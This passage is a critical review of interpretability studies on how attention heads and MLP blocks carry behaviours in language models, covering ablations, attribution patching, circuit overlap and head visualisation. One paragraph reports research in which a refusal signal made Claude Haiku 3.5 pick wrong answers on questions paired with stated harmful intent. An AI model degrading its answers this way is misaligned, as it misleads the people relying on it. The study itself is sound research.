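To find the layers, Agarwal and colleagues applied the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at every layer, a technique called the logit lens. In 70–100% of the errors with a clear lead, depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. They infer that the model determines the sign there, reasoning that an earlier error would have been visible earlier. That doesn't follow, because the logit lens can only detect a sign that the stream already encodes in the form used for output, and earlier layers could encode it differently. In the athlete example, the sport also reached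 the output late, although the model had retrieved it much earlier.

### From one head to several MLP layers

Agarwal and colleagues next removed one attention head, then one MLP layer, then the five MLP layers they had identified in each model. For comparison, they removed 40 random sets of five MLP layers. The table gives the average change in the lead on errors. Most results come from the new cases, and an asterisk marks those from the cases used to choose the components.

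| Model and task | Largest drop, one head | Largest drop, one MLP layer | Identified MLP layers together | Random sets, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, determinants | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Llama, determinants | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Mistral, determinants | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Phi, determinants | −0.46* | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 |
| Qwen, determinants | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |
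| Gemma, integration | −0.45 | −0.63 | −0.91 | +0.03 |
| Llama, integration | Not tested | −3.46 | −7.09 | −0.29 |
| Mistral, integration | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Phi, integration | −0.23* | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Qwen, integration | −0.12* | −0.46 | −0.98 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, Llama and Qwen, removing the identified layers together lowered the lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits, more on average than any of the 40 random sets did. The random sets had the same number of layers but were apparently not matched for depth. Most of the identified layers are near the top of the model, so some of the difference may come from their position.

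The appendices give conflicting accounts of what the researchers removed. In one, they replaced an MLP layer's output with its average, and in another, they removed only the part that favours one sign over the other. In a separate experiment, the second method lowered Llama's lead by 0.86 logits at layer 79, about half the 1.79 in the table, so the table's results probably come from the first method.

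Agarwal and colleagues interpret small single-layer effects and a large joint effect as redundancy, with self-repair hiding the loss of any one layer. Adding up the single-layer losses supports this in only one row, Qwen on determinants. There, removing the two strongest layers one at a time lost 0.46 and 0.42 logits, so removing five layers together would lose at most about 2.1 if their effects added. The actual loss was 2.5. In the other five rows for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, additive losses could account for the whole joint effect.

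Agarwal and colleagues tested heads much less thoroughly than MLP layers. They ablated between 5 and 12 heads per model, although Llama and Qwen each have more than 5,000. They chose these heads mainly by direct contribution to the output and removed them only at the position just before the sign. They didn't remove heads jointly in Llama, Qwen or Phi, because the single heads had shown no effect. By the same reasoning, they could have dismissed Qwen's MLP layers, none of which caused a loss of more than half a logit when removed alone. They switched off all the attention at once in only one of Qwen's 80 layers, layer 77, and this corrected no errors.

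### What a study of heads alone would have concluded

In Llama, the strongest head tested on determinants changed the lead by 0.03 logits. A researcher who tested only heads would probably have concluded that the behaviour was spread over very many heads or had no identifiable location. But Llama is the one model where single MLP layers have large effects, so testing MLP layers one at a time would have found them. In Qwen, the same search would have given only weak hints, and the effect becomes clear when the layers are tested together.

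Gemma is the main exception to the finding that single heads have little effect. Agarwal and colleagues say that no head lowered the lead by more than 0.46 logits, but in their results for integration by parts, removing one head in layer 60 lowered it by 1.01 in the cases used to choose components, and removing another raised it by 1.36. These effects shrank to 0.45 and 0.51 in the new cases. Researchers studying heads would have reported two opposing heads and correctly concluded that they matter.

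The heads that supported the wrong sign could also fairly be said to matter about as much as the MLP layers. Removing all of these heads lowered Gemma's lead by 0.80 logits across the 73 new cases, and removing the identified MLP layers lowered it by 0.91. Agarwal and colleagues make the gap look wider by comparing 0.80 with 1.73, but the second figure covers only the 45 cases with a lead of at least 2. The heads added almost nothing directly to the sign's logit, so they must affect it through later components, probably the MLP blocks. If so, removing either the heads or the blocks could destroy part of the same effect.

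Relying on direct contributions would have misled a researcher studying Phi. One head in layer 36 contributed 2.89 logits to the wrong sign on determinants, more than any MLP layer, but removing it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and the effect vanished when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test. Removing random sets of MLP layers caused a far larger drop on determinants than removing the identified sets. Removing the 15 MLP layers with the largest contributions lowered the lead by 1.34 logits, compared with a median lead of 17.8. In Mistral, the average effects are also close to zero for both heads and MLP layers. The ablations therefore give little evidence that either heads or MLP layers are responsible for the behaviour in these two models.

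### Changing the sign

Agarwal and colleagues then tried to make the models write the other sign. They took the model's output weights for "−", subtracted those for "+", and scaled the result to a unit vector $\hat d$. At two MLP layers per model, they changed the output $h$ to

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the part of the output along the sign direction, while $\alpha = 3$ reverses that part and doubles its size, so a push of 2 towards minus becomes a push of 4 towards plus. The table shows the results at $\alpha = 3$ for errors where the model had written a minus.

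| Model | Signs changed, determinants | Signs changed, integration | Average change in lead, determinants | Average change in lead, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 33 of 61 | −6.2 | −6.3 |
| Llama | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 | −4.5 | −17.9 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 69 of 91 | −0.7 | −6.8 |
| Phi | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 | −8.8 | −14.9 |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 13 of 35 | −7.8 | −7.4 |

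A random direction of matched size changed 1 sign in 923, so general disturbance doesn't explain these results. But the edit removes minuses whether they are right or wrong. In Llama, it also spoiled 131 of 138 correct minuses on determinants and left all 72 correct pluses unchanged.

Agarwal and colleagues present Phi as proof that researchers can locate a behaviour precisely and still be unable to change it. Phi had the most consistent late peaks, with 97% of its determinant errors and 100% of its integration errors peaking in the last quarter, and it had the fewest changed signs. Yet on determinants, the minus sign's lead fell further in Phi than in any other model. The lead started at 17.8, so a drop of 8.8 still left the minus well ahead, and the sign rarely changed. Counting changed signs doesn't show this drop, much as accuracy didn't show the additive losses among induction heads.

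Phi is also a weak example of a located behaviour. The last quarter of the model is ten of its 40 layers, and removing the layers that Agarwal and colleagues had singled out barely affected the error. They describe the sign as being written across about 15 layers. They had established the depth at which the sign becomes readable, which is a much looser result than identifying a set of components the model depends on.

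Mistral shows the opposite mismatch. Removing its identified layers lowered the lead by only about 0.3 logits on average, yet pushing two of them towards plus changed 76% of the wrong minuses in integration by parts. Many of Mistral's leads were small, so a modest push could reverse them. As with an edited fact, a researcher can change the output by intervening on a layer whose removal has little effect on it.

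## Six tasks with every head and MLP block scored

Few of the studies described so far tested heads and MLP blocks on equal terms. Agarwal and colleagues removed both, but they tried at most 12 heads per model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored every head and MLP block in five models on six tasks. The highest-scoring components were largely the same across tasks, and many of them were MLP blocks. Removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit.

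### Estimating thousands of patches from a few gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. Qwen3 4B, the largest of the five models, has 1,152 heads and 36 MLP blocks, so patching each one on 1,000 examples would take almost 1.2 million runs per task. Testing the connections between components takes far more runs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small, which has only 156 heads and MLP blocks.

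Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

$$\text{score}_c = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)\cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are the component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. The last factor is the gradient, the rate at which $L$ changes as the output changes. Suppose the output is a single number that falls from 2 to 0 on the corrupted prompt, and $L$ rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in output. The score is −1, which means patching is predicted to lower the log-probability by 1. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so a sweep takes two forward passes and one backward pass per example.

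The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly with the component's output. If the response is flat at the clean prompt, the gradient is zero and the component scores zero, even if replacing its whole output would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), blends the clean and corrupted prompts' token vectors in several proportions (five were enough) and averages the gradients. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from plain attribution patching, but circuits from activation patching sometimes did better than both.

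Relevance patching changes how the gradient is computed. Li and Subramani's version treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants during the backward pass, and a neuron's non-linear function as multiplication by a fixed ratio. Jafari and colleagues introduced the method in *RelP* (2025) and found that its scores came closer to real activation patching than plain attribution patching did, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. But when attention weights are held constant, as in Olsson and colleagues' main ablations, the scores leave out a component's effect on where later heads attend, so the method can underrate previous-token heads and S-inhibition heads.

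### Components that matter only together

Scoring every component individually leaves combinations untested. The 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. At 100 prompts per second, testing every pair on 1,000 prompts would take two months, and testing every triple would take more than 56 years.

Averaged gradients can help a little, because the blends change all components at once. In the earlier example, heads A and B together supplied 3 logits. Suppose each head's signal, $a$ or $b$, rises from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one. If either head is enough, the output could be $3\min(a+b, 1)$. If both are needed, it could be $3ab$. The table shows the loss each method would attribute to head A.

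| How the heads combine | Ablating A | Gradient at the clean prompt | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add (2 and 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both must work | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

When either head alone is enough, the output stops rising halfway along the path. The gradient is 3 in the first half and 0 in the second, so it averages 1.5. EAP-IG can therefore find a redundant head that ablation misses, but you can't tell from its score whether the heads are redundant or both indispensable. The split is this even only if both signals grow steadily as the prompts blend, which may not happen in real heads.

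In practice, the approximation can fail badly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, which removes connections in turn and measures each removal's effect on the remaining circuit. In the four larger of the paper's five Pythia models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy on a copying task. EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2–15%, and they needed two to five times as many connections to keep half. EAP-IG ranks each connection separately, so it can select connections that don't join up into a working path. But ACDC requires a lot of compute. The extraction took about 736 GPU-hours, although the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

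### What the sweep found

Li and Subramani studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. The tasks were:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- the John-and-Mary task
- choosing the letter of an object's colour after reading a passage
- easy school science questions
- harder school science questions.

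For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers listed the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components on at least half of its lists. They measured reuse as the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, each list has 70 components, so if 62 are in the circuit, that example's share is 88.6%.

That was also the median across models and tasks under EAP-IG, while the median under relevance patching was 78.4%. The same analysis on individual MLP neurons gave medians of only 3.9% and 4.5%. So examples of the same task rely on much the same heads and blocks, but largely on different neurons.

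Reuse is high partly because the lists contain so many MLP blocks. These blocks make up about 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B, but Li and Subramani say they make up to 41% of a circuit, and a table in their appendix lists 49% for addition. In the two Gemma models, the average shares under EAP-IG were 93.5% and 98.5%. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks and each list has 24 places, so if blocks usually outscore heads, nearly the same blocks must appear on every list. Blocks also have an advantage in size, since a block in Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 neurons and counts as one component, while the attention in the same layer counts as 24.

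### A control without enough MLP blocks

To check that the circuits mattered, Li and Subramani zeroed each one and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They also zeroed a random control set, which they describe as drawn from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. This type-matched control is a good idea, because removing 20 MLP blocks would damage a model more than removing 20 heads. Their measure of necessity is the extra damage from removing the circuit, as a share of the intact model's accuracy:

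$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{control removed}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit removed}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

It averaged 0.56 under EAP-IG and 0.11 under relevance patching.

The EAP-IG controls can't have fully matched the circuits, because every EAP-IG circuit in the published main results contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, which leaves too few for a control set of equal size. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B consists of 24 MLP blocks, which leaves two for the control, and the one in Llama 3.2 3B contains all 28, which leaves none. If the controls contained fewer blocks than the circuits, the figure of 0.56 overstates how much the particular choice of components matters.

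Relevance patching selected fewer MLP blocks in the two Gemma models, so a full match was possible there. Necessity was only 0.11 and 0.08, which could mean that the choice of blocks matters little or that relevance patching chose less important ones.

### Damage to other tasks

Li and Subramani next removed each task's circuit and tested the model on the other five tasks. Their specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is removed. If accuracy falls by 60 points in the first case and by an average of 59 in the second, the gap is 1 point.

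| Model | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

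The average gap of 5.4 under relevance patching comes almost entirely from the Gemma models, where the circuits were moderately specific. In the other three models, the gap was close to zero under both methods.

Two tasks can have a gap near zero even if they use different mechanisms, because zeroing most of a model's MLP blocks may ruin its performance on any task. Once accuracy is as low as it can go, zeroing a more specific circuit can't lower it further. Smaller circuits are a better test. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components for each example (3 to 12 components), the addition circuit was specific in most models.

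Addition also stood out in pairwise comparisons of circuits, which used only components that appeared on every example's list. When the components found in the addition circuit but not in the other task's circuit were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For the remaining tasks, removing the components unique to one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The test can therefore detect task-specific components, but it found them clearly for only one of the six tasks.

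### Two methods, two circuits

The choice of attribution method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. For two lists of 60 components, these overlaps mean about 22 and 43 shared components. Two random lists of that size from Llama 3.2 3B would share about five.

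Some of the disagreement probably comes from how relevance patching treats attention. EAP-IG selected more components from early layers, where components often work by changing what later heads attend to, and relevance patching leaves out that effect. A researcher who used only one method could easily mistake its biases for facts about the task. The finding that circuits made of heads and blocks have low specificity is more robust, at least in the Llama and Qwen models, where both methods produced it.

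### The three heads in every circuit

In Llama 3.2 3B, the six EAP-IG circuits had 14 MLP blocks and three heads in common. Random selections with the same numbers of MLP blocks would share about three blocks, so the circuits' size alone does not explain the agreement between tasks.

Li and Subramani examined where the three heads attend from the last position of 16 prompts per task. Head 10 in layer 4 gave 76% of its attention to the marker that begins every text and less than 10% to the body of the prompt, a pattern known as an attention sink. Head 18 in layer 15 gave 74% to the body, a higher share than 99.9% of the model's heads. It concentrated on what each task was about, with 34% of its attention going to the digits in addition, 47% to the names in the John-and-Mary task and 47% to the true and false values in logic. Head 21 in layer 9 divided its attention between the opening marker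 and the body. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attended to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads did.

The second of these heads seems to collect the relevant words whatever the task, which would explain why a study of any one task might name it as that task's head. But Li and Subramani recorded only attention, not what the heads write, and they didn't ablate the three heads separately. The attention sink's score is also puzzling, because EAP-IG multiplies by the difference between a component's clean and corrupted outputs, so a head that wrote the same vector on both prompts would score zero. This head must write something that varies with the prompt, perhaps at earlier positions.

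### Part of the mechanism or general machinery

Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLP blocks do general work that every task depends on, such as converting tokens into a usable form. The earlier results on the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small and the first layers of Qwen3.5-9B make this plausible for the earliest layers. Copying a name requires such a block, but so does nearly everything else the model does.

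The scores suggest that the shared blocks do more than such constant work. A block with the same output on both prompts would score zero, so a shared block's output must depend on the digits or names that differ. However, the block may only be passing that difference on, since every block downstream of a changed word receives a changed input. Zero ablation also removes a block's constant work, but when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead, the average gaps rose only to 1.6 and 6.9 points.

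The neuron results show that two tasks can use the same block but depend on different neurons within it. A sweep of whole blocks would count that block as common to both tasks. Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for the two sets of science questions, and removing a task's own neurons lowered its score by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's. Shared blocks are therefore weak evidence of a shared algorithm. The same caution applies to the 2024 finding by Merullo and colleagues that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium had 78% of their heads in common.

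Neuron circuits leave out most of what the model uses on any one example, because so few neurons recur. On the John-and-Mary task, removing the recurring neurons didn't change accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also tested sparse features, which are directions that a separately trained network finds in the residual stream. Removing the 256 features that recurred across John-and-Mary examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

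### Different circuits for the same copying

Differences between circuits can also mean less than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers used words from a different frequency range in each of four conditions, added a mixed control condition, and ran three extractions per condition in each model.

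In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections recurred in all three circuits extracted from the same frequency range, yet a circuit from one extraction worked equally well on the examples from another. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The low overlap between EAP-IG and relevance patching therefore doesn't prove that the two methods found different mechanisms.

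The stricter core, made of connections found in all five conditions, was rich in previous-token heads and, in the three largest models, induction heads. It contained every induction head in the 1-billion-parameter model and seven of eight in the 410-million-parameter one. Heads that attend mainly to the opening marker were rare in this core, although Li and Subramani found one in all six of their circuits. For literal copying, a search that included MLP blocks still found the heads that earlier researchers had named.

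But the strict core was not sufficient on its own. It recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Keeping all the outputs of every component in the core, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Tests that keep or remove whole heads can't detect this difference.

The study varied the words but not the task, so its shared core can't show whether components are specific to one task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this more directly in a control experiment, training ten small transformers on two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the heads in the upper three of four layers disrupted copying but not recall, while removing the MLP blocks in the same layers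 disrupted recall but not copying. Circuits for the two rules had an average overlap of 0.21, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. Heads and MLP blocks can therefore support separate behaviours, at least in tiny models trained on tasks that favour this separation.

### Groups of heads that share keys and values

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of the attention layers determines whether a few heads carry a behaviour. Pythia models use ordinary attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until performance fell by 80%.

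| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John-and-Mary task | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | Can't do task | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts that all three models know | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The contrast is large, although the text lists eight ablations for facts in the smallest Qwen model but the results table lists one. The units are also unequal, because a KV head serves six query heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B and seven in the 7B model. Venkatesh notes that ablating a KV head disrupts all the query heads it serves. On repeated tokens, six ablations could therefore disable up to 36 or 42 query heads, more than the 22 or 28 that had to be ablated in Pythia models of similar size. For facts and names, the difference remains even when query heads are counted this way.

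In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both facts and names was in the first layer. Ablating a head there could disrupt the processing of any text. Venkatesh's negative control, a random head from a middle layer, doesn't rule this out, and he didn't test whether the same ablation affected an unrelated task. Ablating one head may be enough to break a behaviour even if that head isn't specific to it, so these results don't contradict Li and Subramani's.

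Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and that only matched models trained with and without shared keys could isolate the effect of the design. In his most concentrated result, removing a single KV head ends factual recall. But he ablated no MLP blocks, so it is unclear how much of the recall takes place in the MLP blocks above that head.

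## What a single head does across all kinds of text

The studies so far tested heads on one task or a few. But a head that matters for multiple-choice questions may mostly do something else, because such questions make up a tiny part of the text a model processes. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) therefore started from ordinary text. The HeadVis tool, from the AI company Anthropic, shows where a head attends across a large and varied dataset. They used it on four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024. Two of these heads already had labels from work on a single task, and both labels proved too narrow.

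### Why a head attends where it does

An attention map shows where a head attends but not why. To find the reasons, Luger and colleagues used a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). It builds on sparse features, the learned directions in the residual stream that Li and Subramani also tested. Each feature is active on some kind of content, such as the name of an aunt or uncle, and the stream at any position is roughly the sum of its active features. The score behind each attention weight is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into one term for every pair of features:

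$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \approx \sum_{a,b} p_a\, r_b\, M_{ab}$$

Here $p_a$ is the strength of feature $a$ at the current position $i$, $r_b$ is the strength of feature $b$ at the earlier position $j$, and $M_{ab}$ is a fixed number computed from the head's query and key matrices. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and $M_{ab}$ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score, which multiplies that position's weight relative to the others by about 20. A pair with a negative $M_{ab}$ lowers the score. Kamath and colleagues also include terms for a constant offset and for whatever the features miss, which makes the sum exact. The terms explain the score of one position, but its final weight also depends on the scores of all the others.

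Kamath and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku 3.5 completes with "Sally". In the textbook account of induction, the head attends to the token that followed "Aunt" last time. The feature pairs showed that the relevant heads also attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because the other heads could no longer compensate.

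### Induction on a rhyme

The first of the four heads in Luger and colleagues' study does a looser kind of induction. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. The strongest pair of features is one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, so only the matching is loose. Other heads match words across languages, antonyms, or the first items of two lists.

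In Haiku 3.5, induction heads in early layers mostly copy literally, and those in middle layers match more loosely. The usual induction score measures only exact token repeats. Studies that choose heads by that score can therefore miss heads that do induction on meaning or sound, and put them in the control group instead.

### Line widths, years and split words

The second head is in an early layer. Earlier work found that it helps the model track the width of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the model's tokenizer splits into those two parts, and between the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

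These behaviours could be a single behaviour if the head received similar input in all three cases. To check, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in every plot. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because directions with a lot of variation may not be the ones that affect attention. But the plots and the examples together make them fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated.

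When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The examples and feature pairs had suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999.

### Selecting more than answers

The third head's label, "answer selection head", comes from Anthropic's earlier work on multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku 3.5 when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. One feature represented being about to answer a multiple-choice question, and a "correct answer" feature was active at 1945. Together, they caused a small group of heads to attend to the right option.

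The texts on which this head was most active contained no multiple-choice questions. When the model classified the sentiment of a text or followed a dialogue between two speakers, the head also found content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it forward. Luger and colleagues describe the head's general role as helping the model repeat earlier context by identifying what the model is about to mention.

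These cases involved different features, so the head might still have been doing many separate things that happened to look alike. Luger and colleagues therefore passed the features through the head's key matrix. Features for different kinds of relevant content were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream but close together after this step, so the head treats them much the same. When they did this for the line-width head's work on years, the nearest features were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad behaviour. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the behaviour precise enough to test on the rest.

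Attention in such heads can also respond to signals unrelated to which answer is right. In *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Haiku 3.5 answered 129 two-option questions with 100% accuracy, but only 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm. The "correct answer" feature still usually favoured the right option. But at the answer-selection heads, a refusal feature paired with features for harmful content and lowered the attention scores, so the heads often attended to the wrong option. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. Goel and colleagues call a head an answer-selection head if selecting answers is at least one of the mechanisms it implements, so these heads may implement other mechanisms too.

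### The city in the wrong country

Luger and colleagues only partly understand the fourth head, which is in a middle layer. It attends mostly between names of places, but also between some names of people and teams. To find the rule it follows, they wrote sentences with one item that didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić was the one who had played for Real Madrid.

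Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and claimed all were in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If membership made no difference, this would happen in about 20%. The head's weights explain the result. The researchers compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices were applied, this fell to −0.47, while the similarity between countries and cities elsewhere was 0.01. The head therefore suppresses attention to members of the same set, which leaves more for the item that doesn't fit.

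On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The feature pairs showed that the "a" carried a Zambian feature, which Luger and colleagues traced to an earlier head that had copied it from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so being a different country from Zambia doesn't explain the much higher attention from Ivory Coast. Other examples didn't involve places. A researcher who tested only the 185 sentences would have found a nearly perfect rule and no sign that it covers only part of what the head does.

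### Several jobs or one broad one

The line-width and answer-selection heads show two ways a label from a narrow task can mislead. The line-width head also does unrelated things, while the answer-selection head does one thing that is broader than its label. This difference affects what an ablation can show. If removing the line-width head disrupted both line breaks and the reading of years, it would be wrong to infer that the two tasks share a mechanism. That inference would probably be right if removing the answer-selection head disrupted both multiple-choice answers and sentiment labels. The heads that Li and Subramani found in the circuits for all six of their tasks could be of either kind.

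Kamath and colleagues give another likely example of heads with a broad function. They asked Haiku 3.5 whether a banana is yellow and found that some heads attended more when the colour fitted the fruit, and others more when it didn't. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Someone who had tested them only on the colour of bananas might have concluded that they dealt specifically with colour.

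Luger and colleagues tested where the four heads attend and what they copy. To learn how much the model depends on each behaviour, researchers would have to ablate the heads on several kinds of text.

### When only the sum is fixed

If a head does three unrelated jobs, it may not be the right unit to study. A model's later layers receive the sum of the heads' outputs, and the same sum can result from many ways of dividing the work among heads. In a language model, it is hard to tell whether a unit is badly chosen or badly understood, because nobody knows in advance what computations to expect.

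Researchers can avoid this problem by generating training sequences from a process with known hidden states. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues did this with one family of processes in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), and found that theory could predict the heads' attention patterns and outputs in detail. Other processes combine several independent parts, and a good predictor must track each part separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers learn to keep the parts in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, although these subspaces overlap almost completely before training.

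*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that the heads need not divide up the parts in the same way. The theory fixes only what all the heads together must contribute to each part. Some heads specialise in one part, some combine to handle a single part, and some contribute to several. The arrangement that emerges depends on the process, the number of heads and the course of training.

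In a hypothetical model with two heads, predicting the next token requires the heads to pass on a combined 0.6 units of information about part A and 0.3 units about part B from some earlier token. The heads could divide these amounts between them in many ways.

| Arrangement | Head 1, part A | Head 1, part B | Head 2, part A | Head 2, part B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialises | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
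| They share part A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both mix the parts | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The columns for each part add up to the same totals in every row, so the three models make identical predictions. Ablating head 1 gives a simple result only in the first model. In the last model, it lowers the contribution to A from 0.6 to −0.3 and raises the contribution to B from 0.3 to 0.5. No description of head 1 alone would explain these numbers, even though the two heads together do something simple. To recover what they do together, the ICML paper introduces "effective subspace attention", which combines the heads' attention patterns with what they write into each subspace.

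The experiments show that trained transformers can share work between heads in this way, but not how often language models do. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* had already described a small case, in which two heads solved a task by combining what they copied from different tokens. Luger and colleagues say they suspect such sharing in large language models but have no confirmed example.

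### Pieces of weight that span heads

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for units in a real, though very small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided each weight matrix into simple pieces that they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

The vector $V_c$ sets what a subcomponent reads from the residual stream, and $U_c$ sets what it produces. The query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a single query subcomponent can affect every head. Training favours divisions in which the model needs few subcomponents on any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded ones, even one chosen to do the most damage, must also not change the output much.

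In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, the model used 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents. Most had weight in every head, and none was confined to a single head. The researchers call this weak evidence that the computations are spread across heads. Subcomponents span all the heads by default, and a subcomponent's weight in a head doesn't show that the head uses it.

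An ablation gave stronger evidence. One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so someone searching by attention would identify it as the previous-token head. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed a single query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them, not just in that one. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on this attention. The heads share a mechanism for choosing the position, but they still seem to do partly different work, because they copy information from largely different subspaces there.

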